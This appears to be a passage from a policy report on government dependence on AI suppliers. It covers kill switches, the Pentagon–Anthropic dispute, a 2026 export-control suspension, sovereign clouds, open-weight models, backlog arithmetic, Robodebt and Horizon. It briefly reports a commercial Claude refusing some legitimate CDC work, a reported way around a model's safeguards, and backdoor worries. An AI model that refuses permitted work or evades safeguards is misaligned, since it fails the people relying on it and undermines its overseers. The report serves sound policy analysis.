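| Supplier's own service | The supplier, at once; the agency can cut off its own access | The supplier, at any time | Usually nothing, because the whole service stops when the supplier withdraws it |
| Government cloud where the supplier keeps some controls | The agency, the cloud operator and, through its filters, the supplier | The supplier can change the filters; a new model may need the agency's approval | The filters, the security software and the model's knowledge |
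| Fixed copy on a closed network | The agency and whoever runs the machines | Nobody outside; a new version has to replace the old one | The model's knowledge and the security of the software around it |
| Open-weight model on the state's own machines | The agency | The agency, if it has engineers who can retrain it | The same, plus the chips, which most states import |

An agency can cut off its access to a hosted service within minutes by blocking it. After President Trump's order against Anthropic in February 2026, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block the company's tools at the firewall, according to the federal district court for the Northern District of California. But a firewall covers only the agency's own network, so it would not stop an integrator from calling the same model from its own servers and passing the answers to the agency.

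When a government runs a fixed copy or an open-weight model, no developer can withdraw or repair the system. Suppose a benefits agency has installed an open-weight model in twelve offices and then learns that it misreads a common medical form. The supplier of a hosted service could correct the fault for every user overnight, but this agency has to find and replace all twelve copies itself.

A frozen model keeps its abilities, but it has no information about later events, and other models improve. If open models catch up with a new closed model in about 13 weeks, as Nagle and Yue estimated, then after about three months a frozen copy of the best closed model would be no better than an open model that anyone can download for free. This delay could be dangerous in cybersecurity. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in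 which the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of an attack on a simulated company network as the best model of eighteen months earlier. An agency defending itself with an eighteen-month-old model could therefore face attackers with far better tools.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Remote control was a central issue in the dispute that led the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's Claude from its systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the case against the company in a memo of 2 March 2026. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of hidden "backdoors", and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

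Anthropic told the California court that its role ended once it had delivered a model to the department or a contractor. It could not "access, alter, or shut down" an installed copy or see what users typed into it. It also could not patch Claude like ordinary software, so any change required training a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before installing. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing.

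Anthropic made the same argument to the federal appeals court in Washington that April, saying it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

The Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. The department did not explain in the record, even in outline, how a back door would work. By August the government backed away from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had an interest in saying that it lacked control, but the department and its contractors had the installed copies and could have looked for a hidden connection. Their failure to describe one is fairly strong evidence that none existed.

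At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the kill switch in real time" and considering instead that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might introduce new limits later. When the court ruled for the Pentagon in September, Katsas wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. His answer to the point about the kill switch, quoted in Bot Mutiny, was that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

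The D.C. Circuit also relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. The court said these had stopped the model from doing work for government users more than once. In one such case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

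The two courts were largely discussing different powers. An installed copy may refuse a request because of how the developer trained it, even when the developer cannot reach it. A user in the middle of an operation might notice little difference, but it matters to the buyer because testers can look for a tendency to refuse, which is in the model from the day it arrives, but not for a decision the supplier has not yet made.

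The department could also have rejected any new version it disliked and kept the old one. This would have protected it from sudden interference but, as Katsas pointed out, not from falling behind. Every developer that trains its own models, including the companies that replaced Anthropic, has this power over the next version.

### The controls OpenAI kept

OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon allows all lawful uses, but it gives OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic had. The company's filters are part of what it calls a "safety stack". *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that OpenAI also keeps control of access and monitoring, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and says it can check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

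Tillipman thinks the government accepted this arrangement because it removed the risk that a supplier would disable a model mid-operation. That seems more accurate about the contract than about the technology. The contract leaves the Pentagon to interpret what the law permits, so OpenAI has less basis for objecting to a particular mission. But a filter that OpenAI operates could still block a lawful request, even by mistake. On the evidence before the California court, Anthropic had no equivalent filter on Claude Gov.

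Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", but hoped the government would want the company's models "even if our safety stack annoys them". In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. If she is right, the department could ask OpenAI to remove any filter that got in the way. OpenAI's bargaining power would then depend on how easily the department could move the work to a rival with fewer filters. Altman predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would do whatever the department wanted.

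### Forcing a supplier to continue

A government that depends on a supplier may try to stop it from leaving. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude. According to the report, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth had already threatened to use one such power, the Defense Production Act.

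The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and the person responsible can be jailed for up to a year. The Act also protects a company from damages claims if obeying the government makes it late in supplying another customer.

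It is less clear whether the government can use the Act to dictate terms of use. Under the implementing rules, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were among its established terms. The department could have answered that it wanted the same model Anthropic already supplied, without two bans that existed only as written terms. A demand that Anthropic train a new model without its built-in limits would have been harder to defend, since Anthropic did not supply such a model. Hegseth instead designated the company a supply chain risk, so the courts did not have to settle the question.

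The government would have had the least need to compel the supplier over copies of the model it already had, because it could have left them running. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute generally has to keep working and seek money afterwards. US law also normally limits a copyright owner to money damages when the federal government uses its work without permission. Anthropic had signed a more flexible kind of agreement with the department, called an "other transaction agreement", which need not follow the ordinary rules on disputes. But even a supplier with a clear right to terminate might find that the government kept using its model and argued about payment later.

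A hosted service is harder to seize because the supplier's engineers have to keep it running. Future versions are also harder to seize because the supplier's researchers have to develop them. A government might force a company to hand over its current model promptly, but it could hardly check whether unwilling researchers were doing their best work on the next one.

### The suspension of June 2026

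In February, the US government threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models. In June, it ordered the company to stop supplying its two newest models to foreigners.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two of its models, the widely available Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as applying to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After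 Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Woodward and Rogoyski report that this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of model weights. Foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

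The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Reports suggested that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed its ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. It also said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find too. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The government published no criteria for its decision, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

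On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Apart from them, only approved American institutions could use it. Fable returned to international users on 1 July with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the first letter.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, so the suspension affected any government that used either one through its service, including agencies in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski report that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, but they do not name the governments. They also report that some businesses' automated work stopped mid-task. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

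The damage was probably limited, because customers could still use Anthropic's older models or a rival's. But nobody knew on 12 June that the suspension would last 19 days. An agency that had started looking for a permanent replacement would have made little progress by the time Fable was available again, because even the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

A future suspension might be narrower but last longer. Cutting off Americans as well as foreigners must have increased the pressure to restore Fable quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. If developers adopt such controls, Washington could cut off a particular country while American customers kept their access.

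The episode also showed that a supplier's promise not to withdraw a service offers no protection if its own government orders it to. Anthropic disagreed with the order, apologised to its customers and said it was trying to restore access, but it still complied within hours. Allies that fly the F-35 depend on American updates in a similar way, but their aircraft can still take off with old data, whereas Fable's customers lost the whole service.

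Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. European governments did this despite decades of alliance with Washington. The comparison helps explain why allies want alternatives, although an AI model starts to fall behind within months, while a navigation system can stay useful for decades.

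### The International Criminal Court's email

Before the suspension, Europeans who worried about American control of their technology often cited a case at the International Criminal Court. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of Israel. Such sanctions normally bar American companies from providing services to the person sanctioned. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

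Microsoft denied that it had "ceased or suspended" its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Microsoft thus acknowledged that Khan lost access, but did not make clear whether it or the court's own staff closed the account. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that Microsoft can or will switch off an institution. It does show that sanctions against one person can disrupt the work of an organisation that relies on an American supplier. If the US government had sanctioned the whole court, Microsoft would have found it much harder to keep serving it.

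In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The change involved about 1,800 workstations. Schleswig-Holstein's move away from Microsoft involved roughly 30,000, and its replacement software shares some components with openDesk, including the email system Open-Xchange.

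Like Schleswig-Holstein, the court was mainly replacing email and office software, which is relatively easy to switch. A court that relied on an American AI model to search millions of pages of evidence might find switching harder, particularly if it had built its case files around that model.

### Local data centres and sovereign clouds

Keeping a system in a local data centre protects a government from some foreign interference, but not from an order like the one in June 2026, which applied to foreign nationals wherever they were. That order would have applied to a European tax authority using Fable 5 even if an American company ran the model from a data centre in the authority's own capital.

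Installing a closed model on machines the authority controls would make it harder for anyone else to switch off. But the developer would first have to agree to hand over the model's weights, and sending them abroad may require an export licence. In January 2025, the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the underlying legal power and used it against Anthropic a year later.

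Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services that are meant to reduce foreign control. The offers differ mainly in who owns and runs the machines.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, is separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud. European companies owned by Amazon run it with staff who live in the EU. Amazon says the service could keep operating if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that authorised European staff would have a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. These safeguards would help if somebody cut a cable or blocked updates. It is less clear whether they would help if the US government ordered Amazon to stop serving a particular customer, because Amazon would still own the business.

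Microsoft has promised European governments that it would go to court to challenge an order to suspend their cloud services. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if they had to take over. These commitments are useful, but a court challenge takes time, and a supplier may have to obey the order while it waits for a ruling. Anthropic, for example, disagreed with an order it received but complied the same day.

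Local ownership offers more protection. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a company set up to run Microsoft's cloud software in French data centres. An American order to Microsoft would not directly stop Bleu's machines, but it could end the supply of updates. Microsoft normally releases security fixes every month, so Bleu could be missing one within weeks, and the risk of running the software would grow with each fix it missed. The French state would have time to move its systems, but it would still have to move them eventually.

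Sovereignty also has several meanings, and suppliers can easily blur them. In June 2025, a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. His answer concerned secrecy, not whether a service keeps running. Encryption with keys held in France might protect the data without keeping the service available.

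For AI, a sovereign cloud also has to include the model. A government might keep its records on a French-owned cloud but use an assistant that sends each question to a model hosted by an American developer. If the US government cut off access to the model, the assistant would stop working, even though the records would be safe. Governments should therefore ask which models the cloud can run without a connection to their developers. There will probably be fewer of these than on the supplier's ordinary cloud, and they may not include the newest models.

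### What open weights cost in capability

Open-weight models give a government the most protection against having a model withdrawn, because once it has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the developer's home country can delete them remotely.

Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least two such servers, and more to serve many users at once. A national government can afford this, though a town council probably cannot. Governments also have to import the chips, and the United States restricts where they can be exported.

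Woodward and Rogoyski describe how British and American government testers compared the ability of Kimi K3 and leading closed models to attack computer systems in July 2026. The same skill is useful for finding weaknesses in one's own systems.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser-engine flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 on average |
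| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap between open and closed models was large for the hardest work, so a national cybersecurity agency could lose a great deal by using an open model. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, and those models would refuse some of these tasks for an ordinary government customer. Open models come much closer on routine work, as Nagle and Yue's comparison suggests, and a benefits office that wants letters summarised may lose little by using one.

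Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which creates a different dependence. Beijing cannot withdraw Kimi K3, but it could stop Chinese companies from releasing the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are both a more capable and a more politically exposed safeguard than people commonly assume. A government using a Chinese model would also need to check it carefully for bias or hidden behaviour.

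In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, calling a model "fully open and sovereign" only if anybody could rebuild it from public data, code and instructions. Most open-weight models fail this test because their developers keep the training data private. The researchers, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, trained a small model from scratch that meets the standard and ranks search results by relevance. They ran most of their experiments on a handful of chips, and the model performed competitively with similar tools built on companies' open weights.

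They did not try to build a general-purpose model, and said it would be unreasonable to compete with the leading developers in every area. Few states could do so either. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, keeping up with the leaders becomes 2 to 3.5 times as expensive every year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced systems. Most governments could realistically aim to run a model that nobody can take away and build some of the smaller tools around it. For the most demanding work, they would have to accept a weaker model or one that another country can switch off.

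## What happens to the public service when a system is shut down?

A government may have the right and the technical means to stop an AI system and still leave it running, because the service that depends on it has to continue. A benefits office can't close for three months while officials look for a better supplier. Its staff may have done the work themselves before the system arrived, but some have since left and others are out of practice.

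### How fast a backlog grows

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 cases a day, and an AI system decides nearly all of them. The agency discovers a serious fault and stops the system. Its remaining caseworkers can decide 2,500 cases a day by hand, so the backlog grows by 7,500 a day. The agency needs 90 days to get a corrected system working, and by then 675,000 cases are waiting.

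The restored system can handle 12,000 cases a day, but 10,000 new cases arrive each day, so the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a day and takes about 338 days to clear. A three-month shutdown therefore disrupts the service for about fourteen months. If the agency takes cases in the order they arrived, the longest wait for a decision is more than two months.

Let a be the number of cases that arrive each day, h the number staff can decide by hand, T the number of days until a replacement works, and c the number of cases the replacement can handle each day. Then

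backlog = (a − h) × T

days to clear it = backlog / (c − a)

The agency can afford to use its off switch only if the backlog stays below the largest it can tolerate, M. This requires

h ≥ a − M / T

The fallback must cover most of the work until a replacement is ready. If the agency could tolerate 100,000 waiting cases, its staff would have to decide about 8,900 a day during a 90-day stop. At 25 cases per person per day, that would take 356 caseworkers, but the agency has only 100. Alternatively, it could keep the 100 caseworkers and arrange to bring in a replacement within 13 days, for example by keeping a second system connected and approved.

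The agency also has to compare the harm from stopping the system with the harm from keeping it running. Over 90 days, a system that gets 1% of cases wrong makes 9,000 mistakes, while stopping it leaves 675,000 people waiting. An official might reasonably keep it running and try to correct its mistakes. The choice is harder if the mistakes are much more serious than a delay, or if they fall mainly on one group.

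A partial shutdown may be possible in that case. Suppose the system makes its mistakes on people with irregular working hours, who account for 2,000 of the 10,000 daily cases. The agency's staff could decide all of these by hand without a backlog. But the agency would also need good records to know which cases the fault affects and separate them from the rest.

### Systems that governments did stop

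The US Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, a tool for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts, in January 2023. This left no gap in service because the department had never put the tool into production. Officials told GAO that SoKAT improved too little on existing tools to justify its cost, so the department kept using those. The department did lose some knowledge because nobody wrote down what the project had taught them, even though it was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

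Australia's Robodebt scheme was much larger, and the government took years to stop it. The scheme compared the income people reported when claiming benefits with their tax records. When the two differed without explanation, it could spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The government could then demand repayment of benefits the person had been fully entitled to.

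The Robodebt scheme ran under several names from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission found that critics were attacking the scheme heavily by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. The main trigger for the change was a case brought by Deanna Amato, a benefit recipient, in which the government consented that month to court orders that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The Canberra Times reports that the agency had continued the scheme for more than six months despite concerns that many debts rested on "legally insufficient" information.

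Robodebt had partly replaced an older process in which staff reviewed suspicious cases by hand. After November 2019, the agency again needed other evidence of earnings before it could raise a debt. In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel 470,000 debts, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program*.

Ordinary fraud investigations continued in the Netherlands after a court ruling led the government to stop using its SyRI system. SyRI combined records from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the government had used it in only a handful of local projects. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government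 did not appeal.

In a more recent Australian case, a system automatically cancelled unemployed people's benefits. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their income support, but the system cancelled some people's payments without this step. The head of the employment department paused one type of cancellation on 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. No new system took over the decisions. The department commissioned a legal review and an independent check of the software, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*.

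Robodebt, SyRI and the cancellation system all looked for debts, fraud or broken rules. When governments stopped them, people kept their money and no queues formed at benefits offices. The government might miss some fraud or collect less in repayments, but it could usually afford the loss. But stopping a system that approves claims leaves people without money until somebody decides their case. Governments also owned these three systems and could stop them without a supplier's cooperation, so they are weak evidence that a government could switch off a rented system that delivers a service.

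Robodebt also shows that a government can leave a system running for reasons unrelated to backlogs. The Australian cabinet had adopted the scheme as a budget measure, so stopping it meant giving up expected savings. It also meant admitting that many of the debts might be unlawful.

### Horizon

The UK's government-owned Post Office has spent more than a decade trying to leave Horizon, a system it could not switch off. Horizon is ordinary software, not AI, and records sales, banking and other transactions at post office counters. The Post Office signed the contract with Fujitsu in July 1999.

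Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, the people who run its branches, for theft, fraud and false accounting. The evidence was cash shortfalls reported by the Horizon software. In December 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned convictions that the courts had not already quashed. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that victims had received more than £1.7 billion in redress by October 2026 and that 87% of claims had been settled.

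The original contract left Fujitsu owning Horizon's core code, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*. The Post Office could not inspect the part that processed transactions and relied on Fujitsu's assurances that it worked. In May 1999, Treasury officials warned Tony Blair, then prime minister, that whoever held the rights could "drive a costly settlement with the Post Office".

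The Post Office began looking for other suppliers in 2012. It tried several times to replace Horizon or reduce Fujitsu's role, but kept extending the contract.

| Date | Event | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 or 2016 | A plan to replace Horizon with an IBM system fails | £40 million |
| After the IBM plan | Post Office extends Fujitsu's contract for at least four years | £107 million |
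| 2021 | Post Office extends the contract to 2024 and plans to move Horizon to Amazon's cloud | £42 million for the extension |
| By 2023 | The move to Amazon's cloud fails | £31 million |
| April and November 2023 | Post Office extends the contract twice more | £16 million and £36 million |
| By early 2025 | Post Office extends the contract to March 2026 | Includes £21 million for upgrades to old technology |
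| 2025 | Post Office drops its in-house replacement, New Branch IT | Not included here |
| November 2025 | Post Office extends the contract to March 2027 | £41 million |

The extensions from 2021 on all came after the High Court's ruling, and the amounts in the table add up to more than £150 million. The BBC and the data firm Tussell estimated in spring 2025 that all extensions since 2012 had totalled more than £600 million. The Post Office would have had to pay somebody to run its branch system anyway, so not all of this was the cost of lock-in. But the total exceeds the £410 million, before tax, that it planned in 2025 to spend on new suppliers.

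Attempts to replace Horizon failed for different reasons. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that the Post Office had been unable to leave because of who owned the code. Without rights to it, IBM would have had to start from scratch, which he thought would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds. In Computer Weekly's *Post Office paid IBM millions when it ended proposed contract*, an anonymous source said instead that Fujitsu had encouraged managers to doubt the IBM plan. The Amazon project, described in Data Center Dynamics' *UK Post Office wasted £31m on failed cloud migration*, would have moved Horizon to Amazon's cloud but kept Fujitsu's code.

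Weak rights to Horizon's software made it expensive for the Post Office to leave the system, but the organisation also seems to have been bad at running large software projects. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports that it abandoned New Branch IT, its own project, and turned to outside suppliers. The Post Office had also bought some rights to Horizon's software for £10 million in 2023, although the BBC could not establish whether these covered the core code.

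By 2025, the government had no fallback that could keep post office branches open without Fujitsu. Baroness Jones, a business minister, told the House of Lords that February that removing the company immediately would mean shutting every local post office (Parallel Parliament, *Post Office Horizon Compensation Scheme*, 2025). Sub-postmasters had managed without Horizon in the 1990s, but they cannot use a paper ledger to check a customer's bank balance or authorise a withdrawal. Jones also said that a newer version of Horizon was, in the High Court's words, "relatively robust". That made it easier to defend keeping the system, though in a 2024 survey of 1,015 sub-postmasters, seven in ten reported an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020.

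The Post Office justified its latest extension of Fujitsu's contract in *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025). It described Horizon as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, all written in outdated versions of programming languages. It said no other product met all its needs without a lot of extra development. It also cited "risk in the transfer of know-how" as a reason not to change supplier quickly. After 26 years, much of the knowledge needed to run Horizon was at Fujitsu.

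The rules governing this contract allow such an extension without competition if changing supplier is impractical and the extra price is no more than half the contract's original value. The Post Office calculated that the extra £41 million was about 4.8% of the original £846.7 million. But the limit applies to each change separately, so every extension in a series can stay within it while the total keeps rising. This extension brought the contract's total value to £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original.

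In June 2026, the Post Office signed a contract with Accenture to take over running Horizon from Fujitsu. This requires transferring "knowledge, ways of working and key people", according to Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*. Accenture will also build the back end of the replacement. The contract for a new till system took longer, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported another postponement at the end of June. By late August, the Post Office had signed that contract with OneView Commerce and another with Escher for a smaller component.

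The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* gives no date for the end of Horizon. The detailed timetable was still in preparation that August, and the new system will reach branches in phases. Fujitsu's contract runs to March 2027, but the Post Office has said it may need another six to twelve months, which could extend the contract to March 2028. Fujitsu may well leave before Horizon is switched off, since Accenture is taking over the old system while it helps build the new one.

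Horizon is more comparable to the platform around an AI model, which holds the records and connects to other systems, than to the model itself. It is therefore a poor guide to how long replacing a model takes. The Pentagon replaced one in about seven months.

The Post Office's Horizon system is evidence of what organisations do when they have no fallback. The Post Office knew that Horizon had contributed to the ruin of hundreds of people and still paid to keep it running, because the alternative was to close its branches. An agency that relied on AI could face the same choice, and might lose more of its own expertise. Post office staff still serve customers and know what they are selling, but caseworkers who have spent five years approving an AI system's recommendations may have forgotten how to decide a difficult claim without one.

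### AI inside ordinary software

An agency can plan for the loss of an AI system only if it knows it has one. Knowing this is becoming harder as suppliers add AI to products governments already use. For example, a chatbot appeared in GSA's building-maintenance software.

State technology chiefs used to ask suppliers whether a product contained AI and whether they could turn it off. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (August 2026), an account of a panel discussion, calls this approach "already obsolete". But the panellists agreed that an off switch was still worth asking for. Charles Rote, Maine's head of information security, wants a setting that lets his staff turn AI off if a security problem arises. Elizabeth Herman of the bank JPMorgan Chase told governments to assume that no cloud service is free of AI.

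Some products have a single switch for all their AI. Others let administrators allow it for one agency and not another, or restrict the data it can use, according to David Resler of GovRAMP, which runs a shared security review for state and local governments. This difference could matter a lot in an emergency. Suppose a benefits office uses software in which AI blocks malicious emails, transcribes phone calls and sorts incoming letters by urgency. If the sorting starts putting urgent appeals at the bottom of the pile, an office with separate switches could turn it off and have staff read the letters. With a single switch, the office would also lose its transcripts and its protection against malicious email.

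The office may also have lost the people who used to sort the letters, even though nobody decided to replace them with AI. If the feature arrived in a routine update and worked well, managers would gradually have moved those staff to other jobs. Nobody would have weighed the savings against the loss of a fallback, as they might have before buying a separate AI system.

In most of its contracts, Georgia now requires suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI, said Shawnzia Thomas, the state's chief information officer. GovRAMP notifies participating agencies when a supplier adds generative AI to a part of a product that handles their data. Rote estimated that without a disclosure requirement, officials do not know what AI a supplier is using "9 times out of 10". This is only an impression, but it suggests that many agencies could not list the features for which they need a fallback.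 Disclosure would help them write that list, but they would still need people who could do the work if those features were shut down.

### Practising without the system

An agency can test its fallback by deliberately switching the system off. In the invented benefits agency, a one-day stop would leave 7,500 cases waiting, which the system could clear in about four days. A week would leave 52,500, which would take 26 days to clear. The agency could therefore run a one-day test fairly often, but would have to think carefully about a longer one. Even a one-day test would show whether staff could decide 2,500 cases and whether they could still open the records they needed.

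The agency could also send 500 randomly chosen cases to caseworkers every day, without showing them the system's recommendation. At 25 cases each, this would keep 20 people in practice. It would also let the agency check the system regularly by comparing its recommendations with the caseworkers' decisions. But the agency would have to keep paying those 20 people, and a manager looking for savings might easily decide they were unnecessary.

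In early 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Claude. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking its employees where they depended on it. Even a one-day practice shutdown beforehand would have revealed some of those dependencies.

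## Which contract terms and technical choices keep the exits open?

An agency that practises working without its AI system may find that it depends on the supplier in ways it never intended. By then, its contract may have years to run. Most measures that would reduce this dependence are cheaper to arrange before the agency signs, while several companies are still competing for the contract.

Two US documents contain many of these measures. One is the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which tells federal agencies how to buy AI. The other is GSA's standard contract clause for AI. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and made the final version mandatory in its new contracts from 19 October.

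### Before the award

A portability requirement makes it easier to replace the supplier, and it costs little if bidders' products already export data well. But the requirement is often too vague. A supplier can hand over every row of a database and still leave the agency with codes that nobody else can read. The March draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required exports to include the data's structure and definitions, in enough detail to rebuild the records "within a separate system". An agency can test such a promise during the competition by having each bidder load and export 1,000 invented case records, which the agency's own engineers then try to rebuild elsewhere. M-25-22 recommends realistic demonstrations partly so that agencies can spot lock-in at this stage.

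Bidders should also state their prices for later years, heavier use and help with leaving. M-25-22 suggests favouring suppliers that publish uniform prices and avoid minimum spending, tied products and exclusive discounts. The $1 ChatGPT deal of August 2025, which set no price after the first year, came weeks before the memo began to apply to new purchases. An agency that requires transparent prices may lose its introductory discount, because a supplier that cannot charge more later has less reason to charge less now. Even when prices are known, the bill can be higher than expected if staff use the system more than planned.

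Knowledge transfer means the supplier documents how the system works and trains the agency's staff or a successor. This makes the system easier to inspect and replace, but it takes engineers' time on both sides, and managers with a deadline will be tempted to postpone it. After 26 years with Fujitsu, the Post Office was still citing the difficulty of transferring know-how as a reason not to leave quickly. An agency would do better to pay for updated documents every few months than to rely on one handover at the end, when the supplier has little to gain from doing it well.

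### In the contract

GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into a system and nearly everything the system produced, including logs. It also gave the government ownership of any fine-tuned version of the model, while the supplier kept the original. Such terms make it easier to replace a supplier, but a supplier that cannot use the data to improve its products may charge more.

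According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the final clause requires the supplier to permanently delete government data and custom work when a contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" (embeddings and indexes help a system search documents). Deletion protects confidentiality, but an agency would lose a fine-tuned model it owns if it forgot to export it first.

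Access to logs helps an agency inspect the system. The final clause entitles agencies to a summary of the steps a system took, the models it used and the sources it searched, but only if the system records them. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Zava advises buyers to retrieve one summary during a trial and look for what is missing. Detailed logs cost money to store and may contain private information.

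For audits, the most useful term in the clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use. Tests on a supplier's demonstration version might give different results. Under M-25-22, agencies that evaluate a system independently must use test data they have defined themselves, and the supplier must give them enough access and time. The right to test is useful only if the agency has people to run the tests. The June draft also exempted trade secrets from the documents suppliers must provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

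A supplier that replaces its model can make an agency's earlier tests obsolete overnight. The final clause therefore requires the supplier to make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to both the old and new models for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 before a minor one. That is long enough to run an existing set of tests, but probably not to create one, and Zava warns that the window is of little use to an agency without its own tests. Thirty days is also far too short to move to another supplier if the new model is worse, so the agency would need to stay on the old version in the meantime. M-25-22 encourages, but does not oblige, agencies to require suppliers to return to the previous version when a new one fails.

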